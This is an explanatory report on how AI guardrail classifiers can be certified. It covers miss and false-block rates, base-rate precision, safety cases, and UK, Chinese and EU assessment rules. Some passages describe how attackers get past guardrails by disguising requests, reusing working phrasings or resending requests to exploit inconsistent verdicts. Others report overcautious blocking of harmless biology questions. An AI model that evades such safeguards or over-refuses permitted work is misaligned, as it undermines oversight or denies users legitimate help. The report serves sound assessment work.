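# Certifying an AI guardrail: the evidence a safety case needs for a probabilistic moderation component

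## Guardrails, safety cases and certification

An AI guardrail is a component that screens the requests people send to an AI system, or the system's answers, and allows, blocks or escalates each one. Companies use guardrails to stop their chatbots from helping with fraud or weapons, for example. Most guardrails are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. They sort some of it wrongly. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, notes that there is no common standard for evaluating these models.

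Certification is an assessor's formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Every guardrail sometimes fails, so an assessor cannot ask for proof that one never will. Certification therefore requires deciding what failure rate is tolerable and what evidence would show that the guardrail meets it.

### From input to action

A guardrail can have an input guard, which checks the user's request, an output guard, which checks the main model's answer, or both. An output guard helps when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. The classifier gives the text a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text that looks more harmful. The guardrail blocks text that scores above a threshold the operator has chosen.

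Guardrails produce scores in different ways. The guardrails in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) end in a classification head, a final layer that produces one number, which a sigmoid function then maps to a score between 0 and 1. Other guardrails are language models that write a verdict. Llama Guard, a family of open guardrail models from Meta, produces "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or piece of a word), without showing a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for local linguistic settings, derives a score from the probability the model assigns to that first token.

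Choosing a threshold is a policy decision, even when a formula sets the value. *Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two methods. One maximises the sum of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items allowed. The other, a pessimistic one, sets the threshold at the lowest score among all known harmful examples, so that the guardrail flags them all. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) started instead from a refusal rate on ordinary use. They set the thresholds of Anthropic's classifiers so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations.

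A guardrail can do more than block a request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company runs classifiers on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. It sends some flagged requests to a less capable model, pauses the conversation for some if the user has turned automatic switching off, and blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

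Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured how the choice of threshold affects a guardrail's errors. They placed Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of written text, in front of a small language model and tested 970 prompts. Of these, 720 were labelled harmful and 250 were harmless, though many of the harmless ones contained alarming words. With a single threshold of 0.5, the share of harmful prompts that were answered fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, while the share of harmless prompts that were refused rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. They also tried two thresholds. Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more, passed those below 0.3, and for those in between scored the language model's answer before release. Compared with the single threshold, this reduced refusals of harmless prompts to 4.0% but raised answers to harmful ones to 5.6%, and 79 of the 970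 prompts needed the extra check. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with nearly all biology queries blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and a false alarm merely frustrating. A retrained classifier later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content, so an assessor has no miss rate to compare with a limit.

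### Guardrails and trained-in refusals

Language models also refuse requests without a guardrail, because their developers train them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, treats safeguards "baked into the model parameters" separately from filters that operate during deployment. Developers commonly use both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals and system-level classifiers as separate layers of protection against cyber misuse, backed by offline detection.

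The difference between a trained-in refusal and a guardrail matters a good deal for certification. A trained-in refusal comes from the same parameters that produce every other answer. It has no threshold to adjust, and a developer can change it only by retraining the model or altering its instructions, which may affect everything else the model does. A guardrail is separate from the main model, so its operator can freeze a version, run a test set through it, count the errors and adjust the threshold without changing the main model.

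The counts should also separate the guardrail from the language model. In the experiment with the 0.5 threshold, Jev let through 22 of the 720 harmful prompts. The language model refused five of those and answered the other 17. The guardrail's miss rate was therefore 3.1%. The combined miss rate of the guardrail and model was 2.4%, which could change if the operator swapped the model. Nobody can test a claim that doesn't specify which rate it refers to.

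### Counting the errors

A hypothetical guardrail will serve as the example from here on. It protects an assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 seeks seriously harmful help. Its developer claims that it misses at most 1% of these and blocks at most 0.1% of harmless conversations. If the guardrail performs exactly at those limits, a day's traffic divides as follows (harmless figures rounded):

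| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful conversation** | 99 (correct block) | 1 (miss) | 100 |
| **Harmless conversation** | 1,000 (false block) | 998,900 (correct pass) | 999,900 |
| **Total** | 1,099 | 998,901 | 1,000,000 |

Four quantities come out of the table:

- The **miss rate** is the share of harmful items that the guardrail lets through: 1 in 100, or 1%. Statisticians call it the false-negative rate, and its complement, the 99% caught, is recall or sensitivity.
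- The **false-block rate** is the share of harmless items that the guardrail stops: 1,000 in 999,900, or 0.1%. This is the false-positive rate, and its complement is specificity.
- **Precision** is the share of blocked items that really are harmful: 99 in 1,099, or about 9%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.

The 9% surprises most people who meet it for the first time. Both error rates look excellent, yet about ten of every eleven blocked conversations are harmless. The reason is that harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1, and a tenth of a percent of a very large group is still a large group. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI behaviour, gives the general formula. With prevalence π, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

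Precision = π · Se / (π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp))

In the example, precision is 0.0001 × 0.99 divided by (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001), or 9.0%. Eliminating misses entirely would raise it only to 9.1%, because precision here depends mostly on the false-block rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live traffic, against 0.38% for the previous generation. In the example, a rate of 0.05% would mean 500 false blocks a day and a precision of about 17%, while 0.38% would mean 3,800 false blocks and a precision of 2.5%.

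The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by its error rates while ignoring how rare the event is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces it to work by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel in 1980. The fallacy occurs wherever a detector looks for something rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect false citations in scientific papers, puts the precision of one such tool at 4.0% if 2% of citations are bad, which means about 24 of every 25 entries it flags would be false alarms.

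Test sets hide the problem because their makers fill them with harmful items. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports on a production guardrail tested on 2,000 conversation turns, 996 of which it should have blocked. It blocked 747 of those and 37 others, a precision of 95%, and missed the remaining 249. Even ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts, is about 7% toxic by Artificial Analysis' count. The guardrail in the example would show a precision of almost 99% at that prevalence. The developer should therefore claim the miss rate and the false-block rate, and calculate precision from the prevalence in the service where the guardrail will run.

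Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. The example guardrail gives the right verdict on 99.90% of conversations, which is lower than the 99.99% a guardrail would score by allowing everything.

One miss a day is about 365 a year, and whether that is tolerable depends on what a single harmful conversation can lead to. The daily totals also affect how an operator can reasonably respond to a block. A thousand false blocks a day may be acceptable if the user only has to rephrase a question. But if a single block closed the user's account, the operator would shut out about ten harmless users for every harmful one, assuming each conversation came from a different person.

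### Why a measured rate may not hold

A test measures a guardrail's error rates on the items in the test. Error rates in live use can differ because the inputs are different, because the guardrail gives a different verdict on the same input, or because someone is looking for inputs that the guardrail gets wrong.

A guardrail's error rates change with ordinary variation in its inputs. At the same threshold, Jev let through 3 of 520 harmful prompts (0.6%) from AdvBench, a set of mostly blunt requests, and 19 of 200 (9.5%) from XSTest, where the unsafe prompts are written as close contrasts to safe ones. False blocks also cluster in particular subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the evaluation firm Vals AI counted Fable 5's refusals as failures, the model's overall score across a range of tasks barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on graduate-level science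 questions dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. A guardrail with an average false-block rate of 0.1% could still be close to useless for biologists.

Statistical methods can limit this uncertainty only within a stated population. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConformalGuard* that a threshold chosen on validation data does not by itself control false alarms in service. Their method controls them if the calibration data and the live data are exchangeable, meaning roughly that nobody could tell from the data which came first. New users or a new language can break that condition, so a claim has to name the users, languages, topics and traffic for which it holds.

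A moderation model may also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), researchers sent identical inputs to several systems more than once. General language models used as judges changed their verdict in 4.0 to 8.6% of cases. Jev did so in 1.0% of cases on one task and never on another, and Llama Guard 3 never did on the one task reported for it. Lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that governs how much chance enters its choice of words, does not always solve the problem. At temperature zero, two models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) still changed their verdict in 2.8% and 7.9% of trials. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) offers plausible causes: rounding that varies with how many requests a chip processes together, routing inside the model that depends on other users' requests, and providers who spread traffic over different hardware.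 Refusals learned in training also vary between runs. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single trial was 98.7% reliable at temperature zero, compared with 92.5% across a range of temperatures.

If a guardrail's verdict on the same request can vary, a user may get a harmful request through by resending it. Suppose every harmful request in the example had a 1% chance of passing each time someone sent it. If the attempts were independent, a user who sent the same request 100 times would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting it through at least once. If instead a fixed 1% of requests always passed and the rest never did, resending a request would not help. A test that sends each item once gives the same 1% miss rate in both cases.

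Attackers are the hardest to describe with a miss rate, because a rate assumes that inputs arrive without regard to the guardrail's weak points, and attackers search for those points. Anthropic warns that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Once someone finds a phrasing that works, they can reuse and share it, and the miss rate for conversations with that phrasing may be close to 100% whatever the average on the test set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and it finds that attackers keep devising new ones. A random sample of past harmful conversations cannot replace a deliberate search for weak points, so the evidence about attackers has to come from people or programs that try to defeat the guardrail.

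### The safety case

With this much uncertainty, test scores alone do not show whether a guardrail is good enough. Engineers in hazardous industries handle the same problem with a safety case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

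*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases spread widely after a fire in July 1988 destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. The public inquiry's first recommendation was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) cites the inquiry's finding that obeying detailed regulations had not been enough to ensure safety.

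A common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the example guardrail, the claim might be that it misses at most 1% of seriously harmful conversations among the assistant's English-speaking users. The evidence might be a test on several hundred such conversations, from which a statistician can calculate a confidence bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the results. The argument connects the evidence to the claim through sub-claims that the test conversations resemble live ones, that the labels are right and that the tested version is the one in service. Each sub-claim needs its own support. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) adds defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence might fail to support the claim. For example, half the test conversations might also have been in the guardrail's training data.

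*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) stresses that a safety case is an argument about outcomes, not a checklist of good practices. Feakins and colleagues think that much of the AI literature has adopted the term but left out much of the method. In their view, developers too often test a finished system, find nothing wrong and call it safe, whereas an aircraft maker would also have to justify decisions from the design stage onward and keep the case current until the aircraft is retired. By their reasoning, a guardrail's safety case would cover the choice of training data and the control of later updates as well as the test results.

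### What a certificate can cover

A certificate for the example guardrail would name its version, threshold and operating conditions, and the two limits of 1% and 0.1%. It would lapse or need review if any of these changed.

To certify a management system, an assessor checks whether the organisation has set responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects faults as the relevant standard requires. A company could pass while its guardrail missed 30% of harmful conversations, provided that it measured the problem and dealt with it by the prescribed process. Buyers who see a certificate on a vendor's website should check whether it covers the management system or the guardrail itself.

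The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an audit as a formal review of whether an organisation or system conforms to relevant standards, policies or procedures. The reviewer can be internal or an independent third party, and the audit may or may not end in a certificate. An audit's value for a guardrail depends on the criteria it uses. An auditor who checks the example guardrail against the developer's own testing procedure can confirm that the developer followed it, but if the procedure sets no limit on the miss rate, the guardrail could pass with any miss rate.

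## How the UK and China assess moderation technology

The UK and China have published criteria for technology that does much the same job as a guardrail. The UK has a scheme for accrediting products that detect terrorism and child abuse material on social media and search services, and applicants have to convince an assessor that their evidence is good. China has a national standard for generative AI services. Among other things, providers have to test their models on set numbers of questions and reach set pass rates.

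### Accreditation under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to issue a Technology Notice to a social media or search company. A notice can require the company to use accredited technology against terrorism content shared publicly, or against child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content shared publicly or privately. For CSEA content, Ofcom can instead require the company to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology. Ofcom can issue a notice only if it considers the notice necessary and proportionate.

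A product becomes accredited when Ofcom, or someone Ofcom appoints, decides that it meets minimum standards of accuracy. The Secretary of State approves those standards on Ofcom's advice. No standards existed for years, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026), the scheme was still not operating in February 2026 as a result, and Ofcom had issued no notices. The UK government published the standards on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026).

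Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), published in May, contains the full draft sent to the Secretary of State for approval. The Secretary of State could change the draft, so an applicant needs to check its thresholds against the September text.

Accreditation in this scheme means that Ofcom may consider naming a product in a notice, not that Ofcom approves of it. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, wanted accreditation to become a respected public mark like the BSI Kitemark, a British product safety certificate, but Ofcom declined. Ofcom also accredits only individual products. Cyacomb, a company that makes detection tools, had suggested accrediting the whole technique of hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Ofcom replied that this could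 defeat the purpose of the standards, which is to check that each developer has taken steps to make its own product accurate.

### How the UK scoring works

The draft has four principles, divided into 16 objectives:

| Principle | Weight | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical performance** | 30% | Performance metrics; dataset quality; reproducible performance; secondary validation by human experts or other means |
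| **Fairness** | 30% | Finding and reducing bias; data processing; interpretability and explainability |
| **Robustness** | 30% | Secure development; consistent performance over time; incident handling and recovery; reliable operation across services, devices and demand; detection and mitigation of threats |
| **Maintainability** | 10% | Risk and update management; quality assurance and monitoring; data retention; customer feedback |

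Ofcom accredits a product, but many of these objectives concern the organisation behind it. All four maintainability objectives, for example, call for the kind of policies, procedures or plans an assessor would look for when certifying a management system.

Each objective has a set of questions, which Ofcom writes separately and can revise without changing the standards. The applicant submits evidence in answer to each one. An assessor gives 5 points for evidence that is robust and comprehensive, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 if the evidence is missing or appears misleading or inaccurate. The score for an objective is the points as a percentage of the maximum:

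Score = 100 × (sum of grades) / (5 × number of questions)

To pass, a product must score at least 80 on performance metrics, 40 on every other objective, 60 on each principle and 60 overall.

If the performance metrics objective has five questions, grades of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 add up to 17 out of 25, or 68%, and the product fails. Grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1 add up to 21, or 84%, and it passes. There is no grade between 1 and 5, so an answer with a notable limitation loses four-fifths of its points, and the product can pass with at most one such answer. An applicant could even leave one of the five questions unanswered and still pass, because grades of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 0 give exactly 80%.

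The other objectives are much easier to pass. Two full answers out of five give 40%, even if the applicant submits nothing for the other three. The threshold for each principle makes up for some of this leniency, and the assessor applies it to the pooled grades for every question under the principle. If each technical performance objective had five questions, a product with 84% for performance metrics and 40% each for dataset quality, reproducibility and validation would have 51 points out of 100 and would fail. To pass, it would need 39 of the 75 points available for those last three objectives, but 40% on each gives it only 30. Pooling also gives more weight to objectives with more questions, so Ofcom can shift the balance by adding a question.

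The overall threshold has no effect. The overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores, so a product that scores at least 60 on each principle also scores at least 60 overall and passes, whatever the weights are. The weights would matter only for comparing products that had already passed.

A developer may have built its product without access to the training data or to the inputs and outputs, for example because it cannot lawfully view abuse images. If the assessor accepts that the developer has a valid reason for lacking evidence on secondary validation, bias or data processing, the assessor leaves those questions out of the score. This is reasonable for abuse images, which few companies can handle, but it means that two products with the same score may have been assessed on different questions.

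### No maximum error rate

The performance metrics objective requires a comprehensive evaluation "against the false positive rate and other appropriate performance metrics". The results must show that the product can detect the content in question, and the developer must have used them to decide that the product is suitable for its intended environments. The draft sets no maximum for the false positive rate or any other error rate. A score of 84 measures the quality of the evidence, not the percentage of content the product detects.

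If a product has a high miss rate, an assessor might well decide that its developer has not shown it can detect the content. But there is no numerical threshold to apply, so another assessor could decide differently. Conversely, a guardrail with a true miss rate of only 1% would fail if its developer had documented the test badly.

The draft names only one error rate, the false positive rate, which for a guardrail is the false-block rate. An applicant could choose "other appropriate" metrics that leave out the miss rate, but would struggle to show that a product detects anything without measuring what it catches. The emphasis on false positives comes from the law's purpose. Ofcom explains that Parliament included accreditation to protect users' rights by reducing the risk that a product wrongly identifies lawful content as illegal. Someone certifying a guardrail against catastrophic misuse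 would worry at least as much about misses.

Ofcom has a fair argument for leaving out a limit, because it does not yet know which service will use a product when it accredits it. The number of lawful items the product would flag depends on the service's traffic, and the harm from each false alarm depends on what the service does next. Ofcom also wanted one set of standards for different technologies and both kinds of content, and terrorism content in particular can require careful judgement about context. It therefore assesses accuracy "in the abstract" and leaves proportionality, privacy and human rights until it is considering a notice to a particular company. At that point it expects to take the false positive rate into account and will consider whether to have the product tested for compatibility with the service.

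However, a standard could require each developer to set maximum miss and false-block rates for its product's intended environment and show that the product meets them, even if the limits differed between products. Without such a requirement, two accredited products could have very different error rates, and a company could not tell from their accreditation alone.

### Why Ofcom dropped independent testing

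In May 2026 Ofcom recommended an audit alone. It had consulted in December 2024 on both that option and a stricter one, which combined the audit with independent performance testing. Ofcom or a third party would have run all the technologies in a category on the same dataset. Ofcom had published an annex on where the data could come from and how to keep developers from seeing it beforehand.

Part of Ofcom's reason is the cost to itself and to developers. It also feared that the extra cost and complexity would discourage companies from applying. Accreditation is voluntary, and one respondent had warned that if only a few products were accredited, their makers might form an oligopoly and charge inflated prices. Ofcom says it aimed for standards that were proportionate and "not unduly high".

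There is little evidence on cost. Cyacomb, Google, the children's charity NSPCC and the games industry body Ukie raised concerns about cost, but Ofcom describes these as "relatively general" and about accreditation as a whole. In the 2024 consultation, Ofcom did not consider the costs of either option in detail, reasoning that accreditation was optional. Its decision therefore rested at least partly on a judgement about how developers would behave.

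Several respondents wanted common tests. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads Britain's work against serious and organised crime, thought testing every product on the same data, including real abuse images, could help build trust in the assessment. Videntifier, which makes hash-matching software, suggested that Ofcom either require developers to report results on named industry databases or give them a standard test database. Another respondent pointed to the US standards institute NIST, which evaluates face recognition technology and returns results quickly.

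Some of the same respondents also said common tests would be hard to set up. The NCA asked who would supply, check and lawfully store the test images. Google pointed out that companies and countries define terrorism and CSEA content differently, so a product could score lower on a common test for following a different definition. One respondent gave the example of a classifier built to detect sexual extortion. It may label a request for abuse images as benign because such requests are outside its task, but a test on a common dataset would count this as a miss.

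The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, argued for strong standards on other grounds. Data protection law requires organisations to process personal data fairly and accurately, and the Office saw a "synergy" between that law and the minimum standards. It thought a robust standard should help companies comply and reduce harm to individuals. This argument supports a demanding standard but does not settle who should run the tests. That choice matters because a wrong match can lead a company to treat an innocent person as a suspected offender.

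Ofcom also decided against telling developers which datasets to use in their own tests, because it would have "no straightforward way to know" whether they had run the tests honestly, or had processed the data before or after the test to make the product look more accurate. The same problem applies equally to the results that developers choose to submit under the audit. Independent testing would have avoided it, because the developer would not have run the test. Under the draft, misleading evidence earns a grade of 0, but only if the assessor notices the problem.

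Ofcom may recover part of what it gave up by checking the technology on the regulated service. The social media company X had asked for continuous evaluation, with performance measured on X itself rather than on hypothetical services. Ofcom replied that it would involve the service concerned when considering a notice, and could then arrange independent compatibility testing. Such a test could be more informative than a general one because it would use the service's own environment. But it is optional and comes after accreditation, so an accredited product may have been tested only by its developer.

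More companies may soon have to rely on these judgements. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom plans to consult on directing certain services to use specific technologies it considers effective. Ofcom has not yet decided whether it or a third party will assess applications, or how software updates will affect a product's accreditation.

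### China's standard and the law

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out basic safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation in 2026. The drafting organisations included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, along with universities and government bodies, so several of the companies that the standard covers helped to write it.

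GB/T marks a recommended national standard, while mandatory ones are marked GB. In practice, the standard is closer to law than "recommended" suggests. According to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of AI services, as well as testing and evaluation, and is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Other rules impose the duty to file, but a company that must file its service with the authorities has a strong reason to meet the standard. CSET's introductory note, however, describes the enforceability of the stricter measures as unclear, given the fierce competition and rapid release of models in China's AI industry.

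The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power and promoting terrorism, violence or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information. A developer outside China would drop some of these risks and add others, but the same testing method would work.

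### China's question banks and pass rates

To test a model, the provider first builds three banks of questions. The first is for checking whether the model's answers are safe, and has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The other two banks have at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer. The provider has to update all three at least once a month.

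The assessor then draws random samples and compares the results with fixed pass rates:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result | Failures allowed in the minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Safe answers, judged by keywords, classifiers or similar tools | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Refusing questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
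| Answering questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The 90% requirement is in the main text of the standard. The sample sizes and the two refusal rates appear only in an appendix of reference methods, so they have a weaker status. For each item in the appendix, the service must achieve every expected result except a few optional ones. Unlike in the UK draft, a good result on one test cannot make up for a bad result on another.

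Using two refusal banks is sensible because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful questions but fail the harmless ones. The harmless questions cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each type. These are close to the subjects on which a Chinese provider would be tempted to refuse, so the test checks for false blocks where they are most likely. Ofcom's draft has nothing comparable, since it leaves the choice of test data to the developer.

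A model can meet the overall pass rates while failing completely on one risk. A bank of 500 questions that should be refused might contain only the minimum of 20 on the promotion of terrorism. On average, a random sample of 300 would include 12 of them. If the model answered all 12 and refused everything else, its refusal rate would be 96%, and it would pass. The test of safe answers has the same weakness. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with 20 questions makes up 1%, so a model could answer unsafely every time on several such risks and still reach 90%. Because the sample is small, a model slightly below the required rate will also sometimes pass by luck.

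The standard suggests that providers use a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is good practice for training, but if a provider used the same questions for the final assessment, the results would partly measure what the model had memorised.

### What the Chinese standard asks of classifiers

Under the Chinese standard, classifiers filter training data, help judge whether a model's answers are safe, and help detect illegal or unhealthy input from users. The last task is the closest to an input guard's. The provider must use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect such input, and must announce rules for suspending service to users who enter it repeatedly.

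The standard requires classifiers to cover all 31 risks but sets no miss rate or false-block rate for them. A classifier that recognised one example of each risk could count as covering them all. The standard is more specific about keyword lists, which need at least 10,000 entries, with 200 for each of the first eight risks and 100 for each form of discrimination. The provider has to update the list every week. But the size of a list may have little to do with how much harmful text it catches.

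The missing error rates also affect the tests of the main model, because a classifier can be used to judge its answers. Suppose 150 of 1,000 answers are unsafe and the classifier recognises 60% of them. It would flag 90 answers, and the model would pass with 91% judged safe. The human check should catch the mistake, since an accurate reviewer would find only 85% safe. For filtered training data, the standard sets a higher threshold for automated checks (98% free of illegal or unhealthy content) than for human ones (96%). It doesn't explain the difference, which would make sense if its drafters expected automated tools to overlook more.

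The 90% test measures a model's answers before an output guard acts on them, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. The result would be the same whether the example guardrail stopped every unsafe answer or none. This definition prevents a provider from using a filter to hide an unsafe model. But a model can pass with 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, and the test does not show how many of those a guardrail would stop before they reached a user.

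### Graded evidence and fixed tests

The two systems are more alike than their scoring suggests. Much of the Chinese assessment also consists of reviewing documents, such as training records, security audits and logs of attacks, and UK applicants also have to submit test results. The systems differ in how they treat a poor result. A model that refuses 94% of the harmful questions fails the Chinese assessment, however good its records are. In the UK, a product with the same result could get full marks if the developer had tested it thoroughly and explained why the result was good enough for the intended use.

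A fixed pass rate is easy to check and hard to dispute, but its value depends on the chosen limit and the test questions. If the example guardrail just met the two Chinese refusal rates on live traffic, it would miss 5 harmful conversations a day and block about 50,000 harmless ones. Only about one blocked conversation in 530 would be harmful. Its real false-block rate would probably be much lower than 5%, because most users ask nothing as sensitive as the questions in the Chinese bank. A pass on 300 sensitive questions therefore does not establish the false-block rate on ordinary ones.

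With graded evidence, Ofcom's assessor can ask whether the test data represents the harm, whether the results hold in the intended environment and whether the product favours some groups of people over others. An assessor cannot determine any of this from the Chinese sample alone. But the grades depend on the assessor's skill and on what developers choose to disclose about tests they ran themselves. The Chinese standard does not guarantee independence either, because providers can use it to assess themselves, although it is also a reference for outside evaluators and government departments.

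Both assessments have a gap in how they cover deliberate attacks. Ofcom's draft asks for evidence that the product can respond to a wide range of attacks but sets no minimum success rate. The Chinese standard requires providers to monitor inputs for attacks, and the assessor checks this monitoring through documents and logs. The standard's refusal test uses questions from a bank, but it does not require anyone to try rewording a refused question to get the model to answer.

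A buyer offered a guardrail with UK accreditation should ask for the miss rate and false-block rate in the developer's application, and for a description of the data used to calculate them. If the seller instead relies on a pass under the Chinese standard, the buyer should ask for the results on each of the 31 risks with the guardrail switched on and off.

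## What AI law, technical standards and auditors ask for

A guardrail developer in Europe or the United States faces laws, voluntary standards and commercial audit schemes, but none of the main ones sets a maximum miss rate or false-block rate. The EU's AI Act comes closest by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to choose its own thresholds before testing. Most of the others concern the company that runs the guardrail or the application around it.

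### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, and many of its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but gives no figure for what is appropriate. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The system must also resist attempts to exploit its weaknesses, such as inputs designed to make the model err.

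Article 9 is more useful for a safety case because it requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. For the example guardrail, these could be the 1% miss rate and the 0.1% false-block rate. A developer who chose a 3% limit after measuring a 2.7% miss rate would not meet this requirement. A developer who chose a 20% limit before testing might meet it, unless an assessor could show that 20% was unsuitable for the guardrail's purpose.

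Article 11 and Annex IV also require the provider to keep technical documentation that covers the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics and the reasons for choosing them, the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people, and a plan for monitoring the system after release. Someone responsible has to date and sign the test reports. A safety case for a guardrail would need nearly all of this, plus an argument that the tests support the claim, which Annex IV does not explicitly require.

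The EU has postponed these duties. The deadline for systems used for the purposes in Annex III has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, there will be few decisions, if any, showing what level of accuracy an authority accepts as appropriate.

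### When a guardrail is a safety component

The Act as adopted defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function for it, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A guardrail that stops an assistant from explaining how to make a weapon arguably fits this definition. But the high-risk rules cover a safety component only if it belongs to a product that needs a third-party assessment under one of the listed product laws, or if its purpose is to protect critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas or electricity.

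On this reading, the example guardrail is not a high-risk system, because it protects a general assistant. The same classifier could become one if it checked dosing advice in a medical device before a patient saw it, or if it blocked dangerous commands from an AI agent to a water company's pumps. A classifier that only looked for cyberattacks on the water company would probably not count, because Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a developer with a borderline product should check the current definition.

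More often, a guardrail will be part of a system that is high-risk for another reason. If a company adds one to a recruitment chatbot, Article 15 applies to the chatbot as a whole. The guardrail's errors then matter because they affect applicants, for instance if it blocks answers written in a dialect. The provider must declare the chatbot's accuracy, but Article 15 does not specifically require a separate miss rate for the guardrail.

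The provider may not know that rate if it bought the guardrail from another company. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use this agreement to obtain the guardrail's test results by language and topic. The article exempts most free, open-source components, so a provider that downloads an open guardrail may have to do all the testing itself.

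### Safeguards in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It treats the most capable ones as posing "systemic risk", and Article 55 requires their providers to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026).

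Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter applies directly to guardrails because it lists input and output filtering among the possible safeguards. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse). Providers must evaluate whether each safeguard works as planned, whether people can bypass or disable it, and whether its effectiveness is likely to change.

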